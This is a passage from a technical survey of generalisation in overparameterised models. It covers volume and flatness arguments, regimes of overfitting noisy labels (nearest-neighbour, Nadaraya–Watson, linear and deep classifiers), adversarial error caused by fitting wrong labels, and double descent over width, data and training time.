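Buzaglo and colleagues' main counting argument requires discrete weights, because the probability of copying the teacher's weights exactly is zero if the weights can take any real value. Two newer results deal with this problem in different ways.

Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, compare the dimensions of sets of solutions instead of counting networks. They assume that the targets are real numbers without noise, that some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher exactly, and that the network is a smooth function of a kind that excludes ReLU. Each example then adds an equation, which generally reduces the dimension of the set of wrong solutions that still fit by one, while the set of correct solutions keeps its dimension. Once the set of wrong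 solutions has the lower dimension, a solution drawn at random from those that fit is correct with probability 1.

For example, suppose the student computes f(x) = abx, where a and b are its weights, and the true function is 2x. The correct settings form the curve ab = 2. Fitting a single example with x ≠ 0 restricts the weights to this curve, so every setting that fits the example is correct for every x.

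If the student has P weights and the correct solutions form a set of dimension s, then P − s + 1 examples are enough. For a teacher with 20 inputs and 3 hidden units and a student with 100 hidden units, now with thresholds, the theorem gives at most 165 examples, although the student has 2,201 weights. This is far fewer than the 9,100 in the discrete case because a noiseless real number contains much more information than a two-class label. For the same reason, the result has little relevance to classifiers trained with cross-entropy, whose labels only determine which logit should be largest.

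Yoshida and colleagues also tested their prediction on MNIST. Guess-and-check was too slow there, so they used Adam to fit the training labels. With Adam, one cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimiser. Yoshida and colleagues also report similar results with a gradient-free search.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the argument about redundant weights to ReLU networks of any depth. Madhow and Wang draw the weights uniformly from all settings that fit the data and lie within fixed limits. They find many large networks that behave like a small one by letting some units in each layer approximately copy it. The remaining units have thresholds that keep their outputs at zero, so the weights leading out of them can take any value. The copied weights can also vary slightly without changing the output much, so this set of networks has positive volume.

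If a network of width w and depth d produces the labels, a randomly chosen network of width W and depth D that fits them has error of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The larger network has about W²D weights, so this bound is much smaller than one proportional to the number of weights when wd is much smaller than W. With w = 5, d = 2 and W = 1,000, it is about 100 times smaller. Madhow and Wang prove similar rates for classifiers and for a random choice that favours fits with a lower cross-entropy loss.

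The theorem also allows for some wrong labels. If a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is roughly Wε, again ignoring logarithms and other factors. With 1 per cent wrong labels, this bound reaches 1 at a width of 100, so it guarantees nothing for networks of ordinary width. Random fits may still perform better than the bound suggests.

### The volume around a trained network

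*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) uses a different method that works for larger networks. It estimates the probability that random initial weights would fall in the region around a trained network's weights where the outputs stay almost the same. For the Pythia model with 31 million parameters, the estimate is about one in 10^(360,000,000).

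The volume hypothesis compares good solutions with bad ones that fit the training data equally well, so such a tiny number does not refute it. Scherlis and Belrose made this comparison by training an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10 photographs, once normally and once while also requiring it to perform badly on a separate set of photographs. Both versions reached a low training loss, but the second generalised worse, and the region around it had a smaller estimated volume.

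This is weaker evidence than a random sample of all fits would be. The method measures the region around one trained network at a time, and it often gives only a lower bound on the volume. Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true values. They also reject the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training chooses each setting with a probability that depends only on its initial probability and its loss. They prefer a weaker version that applies this rule to whole regions of low loss.

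More data can also change which solutions have a large volume. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, point out that the volume hypothesis has to explain why a network trained on little data does not generalise even better. They argue that the solutions found with a small data set have the largest volume for that data set. Better solutions may also fit it, but they take up less of the space until more examples rule out the others.

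### Flatness as a sign of quality

A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss. Flat solutions tend to lie in large regions of low loss, so the volume hypothesis has encouraged people to treat flatness as a sign that a network will generalise. The usual measure is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, and a smaller value means a flatter solution.

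Under cross-entropy loss, a network can become flatter simply by becoming more confident. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, prove this with n equally spaced points on a line, each with an arbitrary label of ±1. For any c > 0, they construct a two-layer ReLU network with yf(x) = c at every training point, whose largest curvature is at most a constant times

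(n²c + 1)e^(−c).

With 100 points, this expression is 4.5 at c = 10, 0.0004 at c = 20 and 0.00000003 at c = 30. We can therefore make the solution as flat as we like by scaling up the outputs, even if every label is random.

The exponential comes from the loss, whose curvature shrinks exponentially as the outputs grow. The weights in the construction grow much more slowly. Squared loss has the same curvature at every output, so larger outputs cannot reduce it. Qiao and Wang cite earlier work on the same kind of network showing that, under squared loss, flat solutions cannot overfit noisy labels and every solution that fits them exactly must be sharp.

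Gradient descent's bias towards flat solutions is less useful under cross-entropy. With a step size of η, it can settle only where the largest curvature is below about 2/η, so under squared loss a large step size rules out the sharp solutions that fit noise. Under cross-entropy, solutions that fit noise can also have curvature below this limit if their logits are large enough. Qiao and Wang do not show that gradient descent reaches the solutions in their construction.

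A sharp solution can also generalise well. In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues observed that multiplying the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network by a positive constant and dividing the second layer by the same constant leaves every prediction unchanged. If the constant is 10, the curvature with respect to the second layer's weights increases a hundredfold, but the network generalises equally well.

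Flatness is more informative when something else limits the network's confidence. Qiao and Wang prove that keeping the weights small, which weight decay encourages, limits the gap between training loss and expected loss on new data. If the network has low excess risk, flatness gives a nearly optimal guarantee for inputs that lie between ones whose labels are genuinely uncertain. These results cover networks that take a single number as input. For a classifier trained towards zero cross-entropy without such limits, low curvature may mean only that its logits are large.

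## Judging the harm done by fitting wrong labels

A classifier that fits every training label also fits the wrong ones. This may hardly affect its predictions on new inputs, or it may ruin them. Training error is zero either way, so we have to measure the harm by the excess risk on new data, especially how that risk changes as the training set grows.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

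*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies training procedures by the limit of their expected test error as the number of examples n goes to infinity. With K classes and a Bayes error of R*, there are three possibilities.

| Overfitting | Limit of the test error |
|---|---|
| Benign | R* |
| Tempered | Above R* but below 1 − 1/K |
| Catastrophic | 1 − 1/K, the same as random guessing |

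These terms describe a training procedure rather than a single trained classifier. The procedure may change with n, for example by using a larger network when there is more data. The terms concern only the error rate, so a procedure can overfit benignly and still produce classifiers that are far too confident in their predictions.

In *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025) call overfitting catastrophic if, for some source of data, the error stays above a fixed positive value however few labels are wrong. This definition is broader than that of Mallinar and colleagues. Suppose 90 per cent of photographs show cats and the rest show dogs, and a procedure memorises the training labels but answers "cat" for every other photograph. It misclassifies every new dog, and so 10 per cent of new photographs, however few training labels are wrong.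 Mallinar and colleagues would call this tempered, but it is catastrophic under the broader definition.

With wrong labels, we also need to distinguish between two kinds of error on new data. Suppose there are two classes and an annotator flips each label with probability p. If a classifier misidentifies the true class with probability e, which we can call its clean error, it disagrees with the annotator's new labels with probability

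p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p + (1 − 2p)e.

If the inputs determine the true class, the Bayes error is p, and overfitting is benign when e tends to zero.

### The nearest-neighbour rule

The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input the label of the closest training example. It interpolates, because the closest example to a training input is that input itself.

Suppose the annotator flips 20 per cent of the labels at random. With enough data, the nearest neighbour of a new input almost always has the same true class. The nearest-neighbour rule then gets the true class wrong only when the neighbour's label was flipped, so the clean error tends to 20 per cent. The error on the annotator's labels tends to 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent, because the neighbour's label and the new label are flipped independently and disagree when exactly one of them is flipped. The Bayes error on those labels is 20 per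 cent.

This overfitting is tempered. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that the nearest-neighbour rule's limiting error is at most twice the Bayes error. If only 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, the limiting error is 1.98 per cent, which may be acceptable.

More data does not remove the excess. Each training example determines the prediction for every input closer to it than to any other example. Doubling n shrinks these regions to about half their size but doubles the number that surround a wrong label, so the regions around wrong labels still cover about a fifth of new inputs. Overfitting is benign only if the region that each wrong label affects shrinks faster than 1/n. A majority vote among the three nearest neighbours would lower the clean error to 10.4 per cent and the error on the annotator's labels to 26.2 per cent, but it would not fit every training label.

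### One parameter that moves a rule between the regimes

The Nadaraya–Watson rule takes a vote among all the training examples, weighted by distance. With labels of ±1, it predicts the sign of

f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ/‖x − xᵢ‖^β.

An example's weight becomes infinite at its own position, so the rule fits every label for any positive β. For inputs spread over d dimensions, Barzilai and colleagues prove that overfitting is catastrophic if β is less than d and tempered if β is greater than d. Luc Devroye and colleagues had shown in 1998 that overfitting is benign when β equals d.

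The reason is how the weights fall off with distance. The number of training examples within a distance r of a new input grows as r^d, so the i-th nearest example is at a distance roughly proportional to i^(1/d) and has a weight proportional to i^(−β/d).

If β = 2d, the weights are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The weights after the first add up to only 0.645, so the nearest example always decides the vote. Actual distances vary around this pattern, so a few other neighbours also matter, but wrong labels still affect a fixed share of new inputs.

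If β = d, the weights are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and their sum grows without limit. The nearest 1,000 examples have a total weight of 7.5. If they all have the same true class and 20 per cent of their labels are wrong, the correct class leads by 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. Flipping the nearest label changes the lead by only 2, so the other examples usually outweigh it. A mislabelled example determines the prediction only at inputs unusually close to it, and such inputs become rarer as the total weight grows.

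If β is less than d, the many distant examples have most of the weight. As β approaches zero, all votes count equally and the rule predicts the majority class everywhere except at the training inputs. Barzilai and colleagues simulated 2,000 examples on a line, with 10 per cent in an interval of one class and the rest in an interval of the other. When β was below 1, the clean error quickly reached 10 per cent at every noise level, because the rule misclassified the whole smaller class. When β was above 1, the error rose gradually and depended on the share of wrong labels.

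The benign case therefore requires exactly the right β. For points on the surface of a sphere in three dimensions, the best value was 2, the dimension of the surface. The true dimension of real data is usually unknown, so Barzilai and colleagues suggest that overestimating β is safer than underestimating it.

### Wrong labels in high dimensions

A linear classifier cannot confine the effect of a wrong label to a small region, because its boundary is flat. But if it has many more features than examples, it can fit the label using a direction in feature space along which new inputs have almost no component, which limits the effect on their predictions.

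*Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) studies the maximum-margin classifier, which gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches when the data are separable. Each input is x = yμ + z, where y = ±1 is the true class, μ is a fixed signal vector and z is random noise in p dimensions. The annotator flips a share η of the labels. In the simplest case, each component of z has variance 1. If p is much larger than the number of training examples n, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal, so adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights barely changes the scores of the others.

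A simplified calculation shows how this works. Treat the training examples' noise vectors as exactly orthogonal to μ and to each other, with squared length p. Let s be the signal's contribution to the score of the true class. To reach a margin of 1, the noise must contribute 1 − s on each correctly labelled example and 1 + s on each wrongly labelled one. The squared length of the weights is then

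s²/‖μ‖² + (n/p)[(1 − η)(1 − s)² + η(1 + s)²],

which is smallest at s = (1 − 2η)/(1 + p/(n‖μ‖²)).

With 100 examples, 100,000 features, 20 per cent wrong labels and a signal of length 15, s is 0.11. The table gives each score multiplied by the example's training label or, for a new example, by its true class.

| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled training example | 0.11 | 0.89 | 1 |
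| Wrongly labelled training example | −0.11 | 1.11 | 1 |
| New example | 0.11 | about 0, give or take 0.03 | about 0.11 |

If the noise is Gaussian, the classifier misclassifies about 2 in 10,000 new examples, even though it fits 20 wrong labels out of 100. Its error measured against the annotator's labels for new examples is 20.01 per cent.

In general, Hashimoto and colleagues show that the error on noisy labels is at most

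η + C/(1 − 2η)² × [ηn/p + 1/‖μ‖² + p/(n‖μ‖⁴)],

where C is a constant, provided p is large enough compared with n. Overfitting is benign if the length of μ is much greater than (p/n)^(1/4). They also prove that this condition is necessary for Gaussian noise when p is much larger than n². In the example, (p/n)^(1/4) is about 5.6. A signal of that length would give an error of about 37 per cent on the annotator's labels, and a signal of length 10 would give about 22 per cent.

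The term ηn/p does not depend on the signal. It is zero when no labels are wrong, and a stronger signal can then make the excess error as small as we like. If some labels are wrong, a stronger signal pushes the mislabelled examples further towards their true class, so fitting them takes larger noise weights. In the simplified calculation, the noise contribution on these examples rises from 1.11 towards 1.6. To reduce this part of the error, we need more features per example.

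Earlier results for noisy labels covered only weak signals and noise of nearly equal strength in every direction. Hashimoto and colleagues allow stronger signals, noise with heavier tails and noise vectors of different lengths, though heavier tails require more features. The noise must still spread over many directions. If nearly all of it lay in 50 directions, 100 noise vectors could not be nearly orthogonal, however many features there were.

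Most results of this kind assume that the number of features grows with the number of examples. Mallinar and colleagues object that real problems have a fixed number of features, however much data we collect. In the linear example, collecting more data with p fixed would increase ηn/p until the classifier could no longer fit all the labels.

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, find a similar threshold for a two-layer convolutional network trained with cross-entropy. With balanced classes and equal noise in nearly every direction, their condition is again that ‖μ‖⁴ must be large compared with p/n. All their labels are correct, so the network memorises only noise in the inputs. This can help if the noise in each class has its own pattern, because what the network memorises from unusual training examples helps it classify similar new ones. Memorising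 randomly flipped labels doesn't bring this benefit, because they have no such pattern.

### Stored noise and expressed noise

In benign overfitting, the classifier memorises the wrong labels, but they hardly affect its predictions on new inputs. Nikolaou measures this memorisation and its effect on new predictions separately, as *storage* and *expression*.

Storage is the information that the trained model contains about the training labels, beyond what can be learned from the inputs. An interpolating classifier stores all the label noise, which is n times the entropy of the label given the input, where n is the number of training examples. Every interpolating classifier trained on n examples from the same source stores the same amount, so storage cannot be used to tell good ones from bad ones.

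The *expressed information* V(x) is the entropy of a classifier's predictions at a new input x when it is retrained on many fresh training sets. It is zero if the predictions are always the same and 1 bit if the classifier predicts each of two classes half the time. For the nearest-neighbour rule with 20 per cent wrong labels, it is 0.72 bits.

For two classes, expressed information is directly related to excess risk. Let π be the probability that the prediction at x differs from the most common prediction there, and let p be the probability that the label at x differs from the best prediction. The excess risk at x is (1 − 2p)π if the most common prediction is the best one, and (1 − 2p)(1 − π) if it is not. For the nearest-neighbour rule, with p and π both 0.2, this gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, the difference between the rule's error rate of 32 per cent and the lowest possible rate of 20 per cent.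 Nikolaou calls it *modal bias* when the most common prediction is not the best one. Overfitting is benign when both expressed information and modal bias tend to zero.

Nikolaou's main example has 4,096 training inputs, each consisting of a whole number from 0 to 7 and 16 random bits. The true class depends only on whether the number is at least 4. The label is wrong with probability 0.2 if the number is even and 0.1 if it is odd, so the Bayes error is 0.15. A classifier that fits every training label stores about 2,437 bits of label noise. Nikolaou compared five learning methods.

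| Method | Average expressed information (bits) | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

All five have a training error of 0.001. They miss a few labels because about 16 pairs of training inputs are identical, and some of these pairs have conflicting labels.

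Nikolaou constructed memorise-and-smooth to show that a method can fit every training label while the wrong ones barely affect its predictions on new inputs. It returns the memorised label for a training input. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same whole number. There are 524,288 possible inputs, so a new one matches a training input less than 1 per cent of the time. The method relies on knowing which feature matters, but a random forest does nearly as well without knowing this. Each of its decision trees memorises labels, and averaging the trees removes most of the effect of this memorisation on new inputs.

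A small neural network's excess risk rose from 0.051 to 0.075 as its training set grew from 256 to 4,096 examples. Its expressed information also rose.

### Choosing a classifier without validation labels

We can also use expressed information to choose between learning methods. We split the labelled data in half, train each candidate once on each half, and compare its two sets of predictions on unlabelled inputs. We then choose the candidate whose two sets disagree least. This requires no validation labels, which would probably be noisy too.

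The halves must not overlap. In five-fold cross-validation, for example, each wrong label is in the training data of four of the five models. Nearest-neighbour classifiers trained on these sets would mostly agree near the wrong label, so comparing their predictions would miss most of the label's effect.

Nikolaou tested the rule on 15 data sets with three kinds of label noise and five random seeds, making 225 cases. The rule chose among six candidates, all flexible enough to fit the training labels. The table gives the average *regret*, which is the chosen candidate's clean test error minus the best candidate's. It also gives compute relative to training on 80 per cent of the data and validating on the rest.

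| Selection method | Regret | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single validation set | 0.0136 | 1.00 |
| Two-fold cross-validation | 0.0098 | 1.24 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.0056 | 4.99 |
| Disagreement between halves | 0.0055 | 1.25 |
| Disagreement plus consensus | 0.0033 | 2.39 |

Choosing at random gave a regret of 0.085. The consensus method also compares each candidate's predictions with a vote among 19 models, which helps to detect modal bias.

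Disagreement alone is misleading when some candidates are too rigid, because a classifier that always predicts "cat" never disagrees with itself. When Nikolaou included all 19 models as candidates, some of them too simple for the task, the rule's regret rose to 0.075, compared with 0.020 for five-fold cross-validation. Considering only models that fit the training labels lowered the rule's regret to 0.046, but it excluded the best model in 85 per cent of cases, because the best model usually did not fit all the noisy labels.

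The rule is also less reliable when the annotator makes one kind of mistake more often than another. Suppose the annotator labels 30 per cent of cats as dogs but never labels a dog as a cat. A classifier that learns these labels well will predict "dog" whenever the true probability of a dog exceeds 0.2/0.7, about 29 per cent, rather than 50 per cent. All the candidates tend to share this bias, so comparing their predictions does not reveal it. When the noise depended on the class, the rule's regret was 0.0121, compared with 0.0100 for five-fold cross-validation.

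Nikolaou used small networks and data sets of at most a few thousand examples, so it is unknown whether the rule works for large deep networks.

### Deep networks

Deep networks usually appear to overfit in a tempered way. Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a large convolutional network, to distinguish animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs. They flipped different shares of the training labels and trained until the network fitted them all. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels. As the training set grew, the error levelled off above the Bayes error, though no experiment can reach the limit of infinite data.

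Consistent with this, Mallinar and colleagues derive tempered overfitting for a related method, kernel regression with the ReLU neural tangent kernel, which approximates some very wide networks. The method's excess squared error levels off at a value roughly proportional to 1/d, where d is the input dimension, so fitting noise does less harm in high dimensions.

Papers agree less about when the harm occurs during training. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* reports benign behaviour in networks whose training is stopped early. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a two-layer convolutional network first fits the correctly labelled examples and learns the signal, then memorises the wrongly labelled ones and generalises worse. But *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) proposes that large, deep image classifiers with competitive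 test performance gain nothing from stopping early, even with many wrong labels. Their overfitting could still be tempered, because the test error could be lowest at the end of training and still be above the Bayes error.

A network that performs badly after memorising wrong labels may still contain useful information about the true classes. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained networks on data in which between 20 and 100 per cent of examples had random labels, in most cases to at least 99 per cent training accuracy. For each class, they found the subspace of each layer's outputs that contained 99 per cent of the variation among examples with that training label, including those labelled wrongly. They then assigned a new input to the class whose subspace was closest in angle to the layer's output for that input.

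With one exception, this method was more accurate than the network for at least one layer. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was up to 119 per cent higher than the network's. Using the true labels to find the subspaces raised this largest improvement to 229 per cent.

Memorisation therefore need not destroy the information about the true classes in every layer, and some of the harm may come from how the later layers use it. The result is less striking than it first appears, partly because many of the networks had low accuracy to begin with, having trained without common regularisers such as dropout. The photographs also contain information about the true classes, so finding it in an early layer does not prove that the network learned it from the correct labels.

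### Vulnerability to small input changes

Even benign overfitting can leave a classifier vulnerable to attacks. A wrong label may affect a region that random inputs almost never reach, but an attacker may be able to move an input there by altering it slightly. *Adversarial error* is the probability that a new input lies within a given distance of a point that the classifier gets wrong.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, prove that fitting wrong labels can make this error large for any classifier. Suppose the inputs fall into N equally likely clusters, each of radius ρ and containing only one true class, and the annotator flips each label with probability η. If the number of training examples is at least

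(N/η) ln(N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every cluster contains a wrongly labelled training example. An interpolating classifier gives the wrong class at that example, which is at most 2ρ from every other point in the cluster. The adversarial error at distance 2ρ is therefore 100 per cent.

With 100 clusters, 1 per cent wrong labels and δ = 0.05, about 76,000 training examples are enough. More data make the problem worse, because they bring more wrong labels. The result applies even to a classifier that is wrong only at the mislabelled training inputs and has zero clean test error. An attacker would have to know those inputs exactly to exploit its mistakes, so a high adversarial error does not always mean attacks are easy to find. The theorem is also less useful if the data fill many dimensions, because covering them with small clusters could require a very large N.

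In experiments with handwritten digits, Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarial error increased with the share of wrong labels among networks with zero training error. They also found wrong labels in the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets. Networks trained to resist attacks failed to fit some of these labels. They also failed to fit some unusual examples with correct labels, and this partly explains their lower accuracy on ordinary test data. Removing the wrong labels was not enough to make ordinary networks robust, so label noise is only one cause of adversarial error.

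*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) extends the guarantee to any distribution of inputs within a bounded region. It also shows that wrong labels placed at random guarantee almost as much vulnerability as those placed by an attacker. In its experiments, however, real annotators' mistakes reduced robustness less than uniformly random ones did for the same kind of classifier, so tests with artificial noise may overstate the danger.

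## Choosing a model size near the interpolation threshold

The harm from fitting wrong labels also depends on the size of the model. If we train wider and wider networks on the same noisy photographs, test error often falls at first, rises near the interpolation threshold (the size at which training error first reaches zero), and then falls again. Researchers call this pattern *double descent*. A network at the threshold can do worse than both a smaller one and a larger one.

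### The first curves

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named the pattern "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). They computed N fixed random features from each of 10,000 handwritten digits and trained only the output weights, using squared loss. When several sets of weights fitted the targets exactly, they chose the one with the smallest norm. As N grew, test error fell, rose to a peak at N = 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability, and then fell below its earlier minimum. Wilson traces the pattern to work three decades earlier by Manfred Opper.

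Belkin and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits in ten classes. The threshold came at about 40,000 weights, or 50 hidden units, with one weight for each of the 4,000 × 10 targets. By the same rule, they estimated that a network might need a billion weights to fit ImageNet. The rule suits squared loss, but cross-entropy does not require exact outputs, so its threshold can come at a smaller size. The safest way to find it is to train networks of several sizes and see where training error reaches zero.

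### Label noise and the CIFAR-10 experiments

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the pattern in deep networks trained with cross-entropy. They varied the width of two convolutional networks, a ResNet18 and a five-layer network. Before training, they changed each CIFAR-10 label to a wrong class with a fixed probability of up to 20 per cent. They trained the ResNets for 4,000 epochs and the five-layer networks for 500,000 steps, mostly without weight decay or dropout.

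When some training labels were wrong, test error peaked near the width at which training error approached zero, and the peak was higher when more labels were wrong. Without added label noise, the CIFAR-10 test error curve only levelled off around this threshold. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, a peak appeared even with the original labels.

Wrong labels, data augmentation and extra training examples all make a data set harder to fit, and each moved the peak to wider networks. The position of the peak therefore depends on the data and the training procedure as well as the number of weights. To account for all of these, Nakkiran and colleagues define the *effective model complexity* as the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches close to zero training error on average. They propose that increasing this complexity lowers test error when it is well below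 or well above the actual number of training examples, but may raise test error when the two are close.

This hypothesis is a useful warning, but it is hard to refute because it allows the error to move in either direction near the threshold and doesn't specify how wide the risky range is.

Nakkiran and colleagues also doubt that the peak requires randomness in the labels. If the wrong labels followed a fixed rule far too complicated for the network to learn, a perfect classifier could predict them all, but the network would behave exactly as it does with random mistakes. On this view, the peak comes from a mismatch between the labels and the functions the network represents easily, which could also explain the peak on CIFAR-100.

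### Why the error peaks

Two training examples illustrate the mechanism. One has features (1, 0) and target +1, and the other has (1, 0.1) and target −1. A linear model with two weights fits both exactly only when the weights are (1, −20). The second weight has to be large because the inputs barely differ while the targets differ by 2. A new input with features (1, 0.5) gets a score of −9.

Adding a third feature, which is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second, allows many weight vectors to fit both targets. The shortest is about (1, −0.2, −2). If the new input's third feature is 0, its score is now 0.9. The extra weight makes the classifier much less sensitive to small changes in the second feature.

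Adding a feature can't increase the length of the shortest weight vector that fits the training data, because the old vector still fits if the new feature has a weight of zero. Under cross-entropy, the same argument applies to the margin. Just past the threshold, a linear classifier can separate the training data only with a margin that is tiny relative to the length of its weight vector, and adding features can't reduce the largest possible margin.

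Belkin and colleagues illustrated the effect by fitting a curve through ten points. After rescaling, the weight vector had a length of about 695 with 40 random ReLU features and about 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 features was visibly smoother. *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019) shows a polynomial of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent, that passes through every training point and still follows the true curve closely. Smoothness helps only if the true function is smooth too, so the second descent is not guaranteed for every problem.

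Linear regression shows how large the peak can be. Suppose the features are independent standard Gaussian variables and the targets are pure noise with variance 1, so the best prediction is always zero. With n examples and d features, the shortest least-squares solution has an expected excess squared error of d/(n − d − 1) if d is less than n − 1, and n/(d − n − 1) if d is greater than n + 1. For 100 examples, this gives:

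| Features | Excess squared error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Nakkiran and colleagues believe that something similar happens in deep networks. At the threshold, effectively only one solution fits the training data, and fitting a few wrong labels spoils its predictions elsewhere. In a larger network, SGD can find a solution that fits the wrong labels with less harm to its other predictions. They describe this as an intuition, and there is still no full explanation for deep networks. The error after the second descent can stay above the Bayes error, as it does in tempered overfitting.

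### More data and longer training

By the same formulas, more data can increase the error. With 100 features, the excess squared error rises from 1.0 at 50 examples to 10 at 90, and falls from 11 at 110 to 1.0 at 200. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this case, where the model stays fixed and the data set grows past the threshold.

Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers to translate German into English and found that, at some model sizes, training on 18,000 examples gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, four times as much data did not improve test performance at a range of widths near the interpolation threshold.

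A large network can also cross the threshold during training, as it fits more labels. Its test error may then fall, rise and fall again in a single run. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (Kubo, Uda and Iida, 2026) describes three fully connected networks, with about 3.7, 9.2 and 14.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10 with 30 per cent wrong labels. Only the largest showed a second descent. It fitted the correct labels during the first 100 epochs and then began to fit the wrong ones, while its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000. The test loss then fell, although the network was still fitting more of the wrong labels.

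By the end, all three networks fitted the correct and wrong labels about equally well. Reaching the threshold is therefore not enough for a second descent, and the network may need considerable spare capacity. The larger networks also had more layers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of depth.

Double descent over training time seems to depend more on label noise than double descent over width does. Nakkiran and colleagues' summary of their experiments lists no case of it without added noise, even on CIFAR-100. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they removed the wrong labels. In their noisy run, a new linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer's features predicted the true classes better than the network's own output layer did. While test performance was recovering, updates to the output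 layer followed the wrong labels more closely than the correct ones. Chou and colleagues therefore warn against treating a late improvement in test performance as evidence that the network has started to learn better features.

### Arithmetic with wrong answers

It is hard to know whether a network trained on photographs has learned the right rule. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, used a task with a known rule, adding two numbers modulo 113. They trained two-layer networks with between 17 and 4,097 hidden units on half of the 12,769 possible sums, after replacing some answers with wrong ones. Test error, measured against the correct answers, showed double descent with several optimisers, activation functions and noise levels. Past the interpolation threshold, wider networks did at least as well as narrower ones, although with some activation functions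 they stopped improving at a certain width.

To see how the networks stored the rule, Liu and Lu also split each hidden unit's weights, which form a wave across the 113 possible inputs, into component frequencies. When they kept only each unit's strongest frequency, test accuracy became nearly perfect, even for networks trained with 80 per cent wrong answers. The other frequencies held most of the memorised wrong answers. The networks had learned the rule, but fitting the wrong answers had hidden it in their outputs.

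Extra width does not help every design. A network that uses the same weights for both numbers gives the same output for a + b and b + a, so it cannot fit wrong labels that differ between the two. Its test accuracy then does not change steadily with width. Liu and Lu suggest that choosing the right amount of regularisation may help such networks more than adding units.

Kubo and colleagues found that networks learned the correct labels first, whereas in Liu and Lu's networks accuracy on the wrong labels rose slightly earlier. Liu and Lu saw the same order on handwritten digits. In both cases they computed each update from the whole training set, while Kubo and colleagues used batches of 512. This may account for the difference, but neither group tested it directly.

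### Measuring the peak in nats

Unlike test error, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it shows more clearly how confident a network is in its mistakes. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) use cross-entropy to investigate which part of the test loss produces the peak.

One paper compares a trained network with a *Bayes predictor*, which averages the class probabilities from all settings of the weights, counting a setting more heavily if it fits the training data well and has a high prior probability. It proves that the trained network's excess cross-entropy on new data is at most the sum of four terms.

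| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Approximation and shift | How much the trained network's excess loss changes when the closest source of data that the network can represent replaces the real one |
| Batch regret | The lowest excess loss that any predictor can guarantee for every source the network can represent |
| Prior cost | How much worse the chosen Bayes predictor's guarantee is than that lowest value |
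| Single-model gap | The most by which the trained network's expected loss exceeds the Bayes predictor's on any of those sources |

If a wider network can represent everything a narrower one can, the batch regret cannot fall as width increases, so it cannot produce the second descent. Cheng and Spiegel illustrate this by calculating the terms exactly for a model that divides a line into bins and chooses one of three probabilities for each bin. As the number of bins grows, the batch regret rises, while the single-model gap rises to a peak and then falls.

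For the main experiment, they trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10, after replacing either 20 or 100 per cent of the labels with random classes. At each width they trained eight networks with SGD. They approximated the Bayes predictor with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each training step so that the weights eventually become samples from the required distribution. Eight runs with ten samples each gave 80 sets of weights to average.

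With completely random labels, the best possible prediction gives each class a probability of 1/10, for a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.303 nats. At width 14, near the threshold, the averaged sample had a test loss of 2.303 nats, while the SGD networks averaged 8.659 nats, about the same as giving every correct label a probability of 1 in 5,800. Test error would not have shown this difference, because every classifier has an expected error of 90 per cent on such labels. With 20 per cent random labels, the SGD networks again had a peak in cross-entropy, but the averaged sample had no pronounced peak.

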